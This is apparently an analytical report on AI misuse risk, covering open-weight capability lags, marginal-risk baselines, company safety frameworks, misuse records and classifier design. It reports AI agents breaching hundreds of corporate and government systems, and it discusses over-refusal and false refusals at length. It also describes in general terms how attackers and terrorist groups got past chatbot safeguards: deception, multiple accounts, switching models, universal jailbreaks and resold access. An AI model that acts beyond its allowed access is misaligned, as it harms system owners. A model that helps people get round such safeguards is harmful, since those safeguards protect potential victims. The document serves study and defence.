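These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's range had fallen since most of 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months, but Epoch AI's general estimate had risen from about three months in October 2025. The lag can also depend on the ability tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likens that model, released in June, to a closed model from the previous December in overall ability and to one from February in hacking.

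The number of months a model lags behind the best ones is a poor guide to how much less an attacker could do with it. CAISI and AISI ran Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came in April 2026, and after a jump like that, a model a few months behind can be much less capable.

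But open-weight models can also catch up quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds the newer Kimi model about equal to one of the strongest closed models of June 2026 on three simulated networks. There may be no gap on a narrower skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

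At least for hacking, then, help of roughly equal quality is available elsewhere for work that the best closed models could already do half a year ago. It isn't available for work that only the newest closed models can do, so refusing that work delays attackers until an equally helpful open-weight model appears. In the weapon example, six months of protection would be worth about $12 million, even if the control were useless after that.

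Defenders can also use the time. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period, in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders to whom Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. (Someone still has to fix them.)

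The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's objection that restricted access leaves out too many defenders, and that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. This is a fair point about who benefits from the delay, but the delay may still be useful. Z.ai itself announced a two-week wait before releasing GLM-5.3's files, to test and strengthen its controls.

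### Scattered facts and organised help

Critics of the argument from availability say that facts scattered across the internet are much less useful than an organised answer from a model that can take follow-up questions. The case of the hacker in Uren's article supports this view. OALABS Research, which examined his files, found that he often gave only vague instructions, and that the AI supplied much of the structure and technical skill he seemed to lack. With a search engine, he would have had to do that work himself. Anthropic's planning trial also supports the critics, because people with Claude did much better than people with only the internet.

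Supporters can reply that another model also organises facts and answers questions. This reply defeats the objection wherever a good enough open-weight model exists, but not where the only alternative is a textbook or a search engine. A developer who argues that the information is already in libraries therefore has a much weaker case than one who can name a downloadable model that gives the same help.

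### When every company makes the same argument

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one when many companies make them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 10%, and every developer ignores any increase below 15%. After ten models the chance is 2.6 times as high, although nobody has broken the rule. Each developer can correctly say that it controls only its own 10%, but potential victims are exposed to the combined increase.

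Companies can also use one another as an excuse. Suppose only two models can help with a certain weapon, and neither has a safeguard. Each company can correctly say that if it alone added a safeguard, it would prevent almost no harm, because attackers would use the other model. But if both companies added safeguards, they would prevent most of the harm. Marginal risk measures the effect of one company's safeguards while other companies' safeguards stay the same, so it doesn't measure how much harm the companies could prevent together.

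Joint action can't undo an open-weight release, so agreement between companies can protect only the abilities that no such model has yet.

Moonshot has a rule that looks like this kind of restraint. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without such measures. Moonshot gave up real capability, and removing the data is harder to undo than refusal training because a jailbreak can't restore material the model never learned.

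The model still outperformed its predecessor, and Moonshot's limit rises whenever a closed developer makes a stronger model. The rule also compares models' abilities but not attackers' access to them. A closed model counts towards the frontier even if its safeguards keep out nearly every attacker, and an open model of the same ability would then give attackers a great deal of new help. If closed developers cite that open release as a reason to loosen their own safeguards, each side is using the other's decisions to justify its own.

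There are also things a company shouldn't do, regardless of what its competitors do. A gun dealer can't justify selling to a customer who says he plans to murder someone on the grounds that the shop next door would sell him the gun. Similarly, a developer should refuse requests for threats against a named person or sexual images of children without calculating how many other models would comply.

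This reasoning helps much less with dual-use questions. When a security engineer and a burglar might type the same words, the developer can't know whether answering would make it an accomplice, and if it had a duty to refuse every such question, it would have to turn away the engineer too. The developer then has to estimate the consequences of answering, which depend partly on what help the burglar could get elsewhere.

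### What to compare a new model with

Every claim about marginal risk depends on a baseline, meaning the situation with which the assessor compares the new model. Suppose novices who use a new model score 65 out of 100 on a planning test. With invented scores for the alternatives, the same result can look alarming or trivial:

| Baseline | Score with the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
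| The internet without AI | 20 | 45 |
| The best models of 2023 | 25 | 40 |
| Last year's best models | 50 | 15 |
| The most helpful model with weak safeguards today | 60 | 5 |

The Frontier Model Forum describes two baselines for comparison. With a static baseline, a developer compares its model with what was available at a fixed date, such as 2023. This standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on, and it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. With a marginal baseline, the developer compares its model with whatever is available now. This keeps the comparison realistic but allows risk to rise gradually, and a single irresponsible release can change the baseline for everyone.

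The Forum calls the choice an open question. Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by using two baselines. To decide whether a particular control would prevent harm this year, a developer has to compare its model with what attackers can use this year. To judge whether the total risk has become unacceptable, it has to compare today's risk with the risk at a fixed date, because a moving baseline hides the growth. A developer that reports both results might find that its control prevents little harm even though the total risk has tripled. It would then have good reason to press for shared rules and better public defences, even if it dropped the control.

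Today's baseline should also be something attackers can use in practice. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe just because it is closed, since its safeguards can fail. The opposite mistake is to count a model as freely available because a specialist once broke it after weeks of work. A fair comparison includes the time and money an attacker would need for each model, and it goes out of date. The developer of a closed model can repeat the comparison every few months and change the safeguards, but open weights can't be withdrawn once they are released.

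### Clauses about rivals

Several companies have written the argument from availability into their safety frameworks, which state when a dangerous ability requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compared its six members' frameworks in June 2025. Companies revise these documents, so the clauses below may not match the current wording.

| Company | What could justify weaker safeguards | Conditions or promises |
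|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another company has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protections | Confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic | Another developer has a model that will pass a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Stay more cautious than that developer and argue for regulation |
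| Google | Others don't adopt similar protocols, or the model is much like widely available ones that haven't demonstrably contributed to severe risks | The Forum lists none |

OpenAI's clause was the narrowest. It required an actual release, whereas Anthropic's could apply when a rival was only on course to pass the threshold. It also required OpenAI to check the overall risk, and showing that a competitor is careless isn't enough to do that.

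The promise to stay more protective than a rival guarantees little when simple techniques defeat the rival's safeguards most of the time, because a company can keep it with safeguards that are only slightly better. Google's condition about demonstrated harm is also weak. As in the earlier weapon example, an unprotected model could go decades without causing a disaster, so the absence of one is little evidence that the model is safe.

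Microsoft, Meta and Amazon instead included the comparison in their definitions of the risk. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that people couldn't achieve with existing resources, and Amazon looked for a material uplift over existing tools and public research. Under these definitions, a company may not need an exception when a rival releases a dangerous model, because its own model can fall below the threshold without a policy change. Outsiders could miss this change in a model's status more easily than the kind of public announcement OpenAI promised.

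Given the lags measured in 2026, an open-weight release would rarely justify weaker safeguards on a company's newest model under a clause like OpenAI's, because the open-weight model would usually be less capable. It could justify them on a model the company released six months earlier. The company would still have to make the case separately for each kind of harm, since an open-weight model that matches the company's model at hacking may be much less useful to someone trying to make a biological virus.

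## Misuse and offensive output recorded in real use

Records of real misuse sometimes show whether an attacker who is refused gives up or switches to another model, which trials with volunteers can't show. These records come mainly from four kinds of source.

| Record | Who writes it | Main strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | Companies that run the models | They can see what the attacker typed | Undetected misuse, and nearly all misuse of downloaded models |
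| Police and court files | Investigators and lawyers | They show what the person went on to do | People nobody caught |
| Incident databases | Researchers, or software that collects news stories | They cover many kinds of harm | Anything the press didn't report |
| Regulators' findings | Agencies with legal powers | They can draw on documents a company would keep private | Harms outside the agency's remit |

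These records include only the cases that someone noticed. If a provider bans 100 accounts for fraud one year and 200 the next, fraud may have doubled, or the provider may have become twice as good at spotting it. Clumsy attackers are easier to catch than careful ones, so the records probably understate how skilled attackers are overall.

Providers seldom publish how many people tried and failed. A threat report describes some of the people who got past the safeguards, which is part of A × b in the earlier formula. Readers can't work out b, the share who succeed, from that alone. A hundred known successes could mean that the safeguards stopped nobody, or that they stopped 99% of ten thousand people.

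Providers are also reporting on themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reasons to play down jailbreaks, because admitting to one hurts their reputation and a written record might later support a negligence suit. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. But a provider can also gain from a dramatic threat report, which advertises its vigilance and its model's abilities.

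### Break-ins with AI help

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to draft ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. That November it disclosed a spying campaign sponsored by the Chinese state in which its model did 80 to 90% of the work, a case that the State of AI Report also covers. The spies targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few, after getting past the model's safeguards by lying about who they were. The model sometimes made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

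The 80 to 90% figure measures a share of the labour, not uplift. A state has trained hackers who could have done the same work more slowly, so q0 may have been high. The hacker in Uren's article is better evidence of uplift because he seemed to lack the skills the model supplied.

Warnings from the autumn of 2026 describe a wider rise in AI-assisted attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published one, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic frameworks, which let an AI model carry out the steps of a break-in largely by itself. Security firms developed such software for authorised tests of their customers' systems.

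According to the NCSC, the frameworks attack no new weaknesses and offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, but they do provide "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because the frameworks work faster than a person, search exhaustively and cost little to run, so an attacker can try far more targets for the same money. This mainly increases the number of attempts rather than the chance that each one succeeds.

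Three weeks earlier, officials had said that the number of software flaws being found was surging but that they hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two warnings are consistent if attackers were mostly exploiting old mistakes, such as a forgotten key, rather than newly found flaws.

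The FBI issued its own notice on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (US agencies now have to call AI "super intelligence".) It dates the campaigns to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits. Another US agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The British and American warnings are good evidence that the problem is growing, but they give little indication of its size because neither includes a count.

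Both warnings single out one framework, ARTEX, which attackers also reportedly used against the European Commission in October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives a rough idea of its spread. Criminals were abusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, and it disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 8 October. A search for ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, and 90% first appeared after the tool had gone from GitHub. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but withdrawing the tool plainly didn't stop it spreading, as one would expect with software people can copy.

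Many of these attackers may never have needed a jailbreak. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A reseller provides access to a company's model through accounts the attacker doesn't own, which weakens identity checks and makes a ban much less of a threat. The hacker in Uren's article also met little resistance from the models he used.

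The NCSC adds that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This supports Uren's view that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems, at least for this kind of attack. The NCSC's observation is little help in assessing attacks that only the newest closed models make possible, because these records don't describe any.

Some of the break-ins of 2026 involved no malicious user. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) reports that AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. An incident database may list these breaches alongside criminal attacks, but better protection against jailbreaks would not have prevented them.

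### Boko Haram's training in jailbreaks

The most detailed account of terrorists using chatbots comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich describes talking to former members of Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria, in summer 2025 and early 2026. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* puts the total at 57 interviews with 27 people.

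The Decoder reports that the Islamic State group has offered training in jailbreaks since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders. Both of Boko Haram's factions have set up dedicated AI units. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), leaders allow only trusted, trained operators to use the tools, and these operators use deception and multiple accounts to get round safeguards. If one chatbot refuses, they try another. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that one commander described the restrictions as manageable.

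This is far more effort than the ten minutes it took to make DPD's chatbot swear, but the group doesn't have to repeat it for every question or every fighter. Once one unit has learned to get past the safeguards, it can do so for everyone else, much as someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. Clymer and colleagues' estimate of how long a novice would persist doesn't fit an organisation that trains specialists.

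The chatbots' contribution is harder to establish. Former members described help with planning attacks, repairing weapons, designing explosives and keeping communications secret. Juelich's study concludes that these improvements together made complex operations possible, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites. But Boko Haram was building bombs long before chatbots existed, so q0 for an ordinary bombing was already high. The chatbots more plausibly helped the group plan and repair things faster, and nobody has measured how many extra attacks or deaths resulted.

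Google disputes that there was much gain. A spokesman said its experts had reviewed the work and found the answers "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse", according to a press report excerpted on the link blog skybrian. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but former fighters may also exaggerate how advanced their group was, and few would be able to tell whether a better weapon owed more to the chatbot or to the person who built it.

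The interviews can't establish that current safeguards have failed to consistently stop organised terrorists, though HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* treats the study as proof of this. The interviewees had last been active in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, and both models and safeguards have changed a great deal since. A newer test is better evidence. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities. Nobody carried out the plans, so their viability was judged only on paper, as in the planning trials.

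A claim can become firmer as it passes into a database, as happened with the Boko Haram study. The OECD's entry *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), which an AI system wrote from news coverage, states that the misuse "directly improved their operational capabilities". It doesn't mention that this claim rests on interviews or that Google disagrees. Counting the entry as a separate source would mean counting the same 27 people twice.

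### Sexualised images from Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent underwear. A user could type the request under someone else's photo, and Grok would post the result publicly. The request took one sentence and a few seconds to write, and it didn't require a jailbreak.

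The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group looked at the images but not the requests, so some of the adults shown may have been imaginary or may have consented. Even if that were true of nine in ten images, about 300,000 would remain.

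On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through Grok to paying subscribers, a change that the British government called insulting to victims. Less than a week later the company said it would stop all users from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened a formal investigation. The European Commission opened another on 26 January. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse began to apply on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the images spread widely on X.

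Tools for making such images had existed for years, but the number of images suggests that Grok added a great deal, so the argument from availability fails badly here. Most of the people who typed those requests would probably never have installed image software, but Grok was already on the page they were reading. Even a weak safeguard could prevent a lot of this kind of harm, because it would deter people who were acting on a whim.

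It would do less against determined offenders. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 downloadable models that people had deliberately retrained to lack safeguards. Offenders who make images of child sexual abuse prefer open models because these models run offline, where hardly anyone can moderate them. Threat reports from companies like xAI or OpenAI will therefore miss many of the worst cases, which police are more likely to find when they seize a computer.

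Model output can also be misused without a jailbreak. DW reports that a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. But a teenager can write a manifesto unaided, and a refusal would hardly have prevented the stabbing.

### What offensive chatbots have cost

Companies were apologising for offensive chatbot output years before ChatGPT. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a bot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. In January 2021 the South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda, about three weeks after launch, because it had made hateful remarks about lesbians and other groups. The country's privacy regulator later fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,000), mainly for using people's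 private messages without proper consent, not for the hateful remarks.

In July 2025 Grok generated public posts praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. Within a week the company announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million.

None of these episodes seems to have done lasting damage to a large company, though how much business the companies lost isn't known. Scatter Lab, a small company, had to withdraw its main product. The large companies' experience is consistent with the first section's suggestion that a deployer can tolerate the occasional rude answer, but the evidence comes from incidents that made the news. The many cases in which a bot swore at a customer who never posted a screenshot presumably did even less damage.

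Both xAI and DPD blamed an update. A deployer that tests for jailbreaks only once, before launch, would miss both failures. Asking the chatbot the same few hundred ordinary and hostile questions after every update takes little effort and would probably have caught them.

### Frequent harms and feared ones

Most of the recorded harms take little effort to cause, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that real users mostly ask for help with low-effort acts. Sexualised images number in the millions. AI-assisted break-ins are now common enough to prompt national warnings, and the State of AI Report notes that fraud with faked voices or video has cost companies eight-figure sums. Terrorists have also used chatbots, but for conventional attacks. HSToday reports that some of Juelich's interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but that is not evidence that they could make them.

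No public record shows that AI has helped anyone cause an epidemic or a chemical attack with mass casualties. A May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the expected effect of AI as "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both views fit what former Boko Haram members described.

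Records of real use are much weaker as forecasts of rare disasters. Righetti put the yearly chance of an epidemic from an engineered virus at 0.15% without AI help and 1.0% with it. If the higher figure had applied since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the chance of four years without such an epidemic would be 0.99⁴, or 96%, compared with 99.4% at the lower figure. Four years without one are therefore almost equally likely whether or not AI has multiplied the risk by nearly seven, and should barely change anyone's estimate of it. If a harm were expected thousands of times a year, even one month without it would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high.

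Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only by past experience. They add that analysts can't attach a probability to a catastrophe nobody has thought of, so they propose systematically inventing and refining scenarios first. The US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would still be guesses, but an insurer has to explain its guess and may lose money if it is too low.

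Forecasters think AI will probably cause a disaster, although it hasn't so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The question covers any event driven by AI, including accidents, so the chance of a disaster from deliberate misuse must be lower.

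The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, takes the scenario approach. A pre-mortem assumes that a failure has happened and works out what led to it. This one looks at mistakes that developers, distributors and governments could make, sketches two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that uses AI. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. (Juelich is another co-author, so the pre-mortem and the Boko Haram study are not fully independent.)

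Writing predictions down before an attack is useful because almost any cause can look obvious afterwards. Casper expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. An attack using a well-protected closed model would prove him wrong, but only if someone defines "poor" in advance, because any model that had helped kill 50 people would look poorly protected. The predictions can't be tested until an attack occurs. They also describe how the first attack will happen, not how likely it is, so a developer can't use them to fill in the probabilities in the formula.

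The predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so a conventional bombing planned with a chatbot wouldn't test them, even if it killed 60 people. Yet the interviews and the Government Accountability Office's test are mostly about bombings. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts to do so. The case for similar importance is weak on expected harm, because an epidemic could kill many more people. The case for hiring the experts is much stronger, because conventional attacks are the kind of terrorism for which real groups are already known to have used these models.

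## What the controls cost

Hiring terrorism experts would cost an AI company a few salaries. Other safeguards impose a far greater burden, much of it on people who never meant any harm.

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| False refusals | Users with harmless requests, especially in biology, chemistry and security |
| Weaker answers | The same users, who may not notice |
| Delay | Users waiting for an answer, or for a model the developer has held back |
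| Computing | The developer, and customers through higher prices |
| Staff | The developer, whose other projects lose people |
| Lost privacy | Every user, including those the safeguards never block |
| Defenders denied tools | Security teams and everyone whose data they protect |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams. The company was also setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

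The loss of privacy is harder to measure. A monitoring system has to read harmless conversations to find the harmful ones. Most users never learn whether a person looked at theirs, so someone with an embarrassing illness may not ask about it.

### Where to put the cut-off

A classifier typically gives each request a score for how harmful it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the classifier stricter. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones (all the counts are invented):

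| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 500 | 89% |
| Middle | 85 | 4,000 | 98% |
| Strict | 97 | 40,000 | 99.8% |

Even the lenient setting blocks about eight harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. It blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 10,000 to one.

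The trade-off also worsens with each tightening. Going from lenient to middle blocks 140 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught, and going from middle to strict blocks 3,000 more.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. In the earlier shop example, each blocked harmless chat cost $1 and each offensive reply cost $20. The shop should choose the lenient setting, which costs about $8 per offensive reply prevented, because moving to the middle setting would cost $140 for each additional reply prevented. In the weapon example, each answer added an expected $1 million of harm. If each blocked chat again costs $1, the developer should choose the strict setting even if the harm estimate is a hundred times too high.

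These calculations assume that blocked users give up. Attackers are probably more willing than innocent people to reword a request and try again, so a real classifier prevents less harm than the table shows.

### Two generations of classifiers

Besides moving the cut-off, a developer can improve the classifier so that it catches more harmful requests for the same number of false refusals. Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers shows that the gain can be large.

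*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype designed to resist attacks above all else. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which was too much for a commercial product. For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless topics used in training, reset the cut-offs and used smaller models as classifiers. This version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

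The 0.38 percentage-point increase in refusals comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, as one would expect from a classifier for chemical weapons content.

Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false refusals they would accept. One limit was an increase of 0.5% on longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They then chose the cut-offs that caught the most jailbreaks within their limits. An organisation can set a tolerance for false refusals just as it does for harmful output.

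The next generation of classifiers needed much less computing to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that screens every conversation by reusing calculations the model has already made. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. Its false alarms can be fairly frequent, because each one uses only some extra computing and the user never notices.

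| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the improvement. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop comes from differences in set-up and measurement. The saving in computing is more impressive. If the older design added about 24% to computing, as it did in 2025, the final one adds less than 1%. The final system also resisted red-teamers best.

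They measured the 0.05% by running the system silently on real traffic for a month and recording what it would have blocked. The figure includes requests that deserved blocking, so the rate of false refusals must be somewhat lower. At 0.05%, a service with 10 million requests a day would still refuse 5,000 of them.

### Scoring refusals and answers together

An average over all traffic can hide a high rate of false refusals among people who ask about sensitive subjects, so researchers have built tests from harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest (2023) has 250 of them, such as how to "kill" a computer process, along with 200 harmful requests for contrast. OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 harmless questions, produced with AI models. Both tests select questions that models are likely to refuse wrongly, so a model's refusal rate on them will be far higher than ordinary users experience.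 Sharma and colleagues, for instance, allowed an increase of up to 5% on OR-Bench, ten times their limit for the longer WildChat exchanges.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The index draws on five sets of tests, including a version of OR-Bench and a new set that uses common jailbreak techniques.

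When a model's safety and helpfulness are combined into one score, the weight given to each can decide which model wins. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 90%. In a weighted average with invented weights, B wins by 91 to 89 if the refusal rate counts double, but A wins by 94 to 92 if it counts five times as much. The weight is a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, and a parcel firm and a virology institute would reasonably disagree about it, so a buyer should look at the two rates separately.

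The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out areas such as bias and data privacy, where the right response depends on judgement or context. The scores are therefore easier to defend, but they are of little use for judging how models handle dual-use requests, which cause some of the most serious false refusals. The testers also ran open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, because an attacker could do the same. A company that installs its own classifier around one of these models may get quite different results.

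### Anthropic's safety margin

Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see how a margin works, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and only those above 70 are likely to be harmful. If the cut-off is 70, an attacker whose request scores 90 can get it through with a trick that lowers the score to 65. If the developer moves the cut-off to 40, the classifier still blocks that request. The same trick would let through requests that originally scored between 40 and 65, but those were probably harmless.

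The margin therefore protects against minor jailbreaks, which get past the classifier but yield only material that the developer blocked as a precaution. However, a universal jailbreak that lowered every score by 60 points would still succeed.

A wide margin also makes bypasses seem more common, because when a developer blocks more harmless requests, people find more ways around the blocks to get harmless answers. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic believed that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor. The company has an interest in that view, but FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak the following month is consistent with it.

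After the model's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that the classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test break-ins, turning a software flaw into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
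| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security fixes, analysing logs | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Prohibited work helps attackers far more than defenders. Security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work, and its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier usually can't determine either from the text of a request.

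Finding software flaws appears in two categories because Anthropic applies a marginal-risk test to it. Fable 5 is allowed to help find flaws that other widely available models could also find, since defenders gain from fixing them. The classifiers should block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The boundary between the two categories will have to move whenever a rival model improves.

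### Who the margin hits

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an early figure from Anthropic that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate would be higher for someone whose work often involves words that trigger the classifier.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a better idea of the effect on scientists. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score dropped to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The safeguards had blocked about four in ten of its correct answers. That overstates the loss for people using the product, because the weaker model would get many of the refused questions right.

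On a separate test of long agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted some of the work to Claude Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the five-point gap doesn't reliably measure the loss caused by the safeguards either.

The controls restricted biologists the most. Anthropic's assessments had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological help that was available nowhere else, so the company launched it in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, which would have made programmers wait because of a danger in biology. Biologists could still use the older models, so they were no worse off than before the launch.

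In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rewritten rules that describe harmless uses in much more detail. In the company's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. If that check is right, most of the earlier rerouting protected nobody and resulted from launching before the classifier was ready. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5.

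Programmers had the same problem to a lesser degree, because the stricter hacking classifier Anthropic added in June flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

### Partial answers and weaker models

A developer can also make each block less of a burden on the user. OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models to either answer a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want, which can work badly. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the company's o3 model two questions that sought the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model fully answered the neutrally worded question and refused the blunter one, so an attacker could get the details by phrasing the request as an engineer would.

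OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an alternative method based on the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between answering in full, giving a general "safe completion" without operational details, and refusing with an explanation and a safer suggestion. It should refuse to give even general information if the user openly states that they intend to cause harm.

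During training, each answer earns a reward:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

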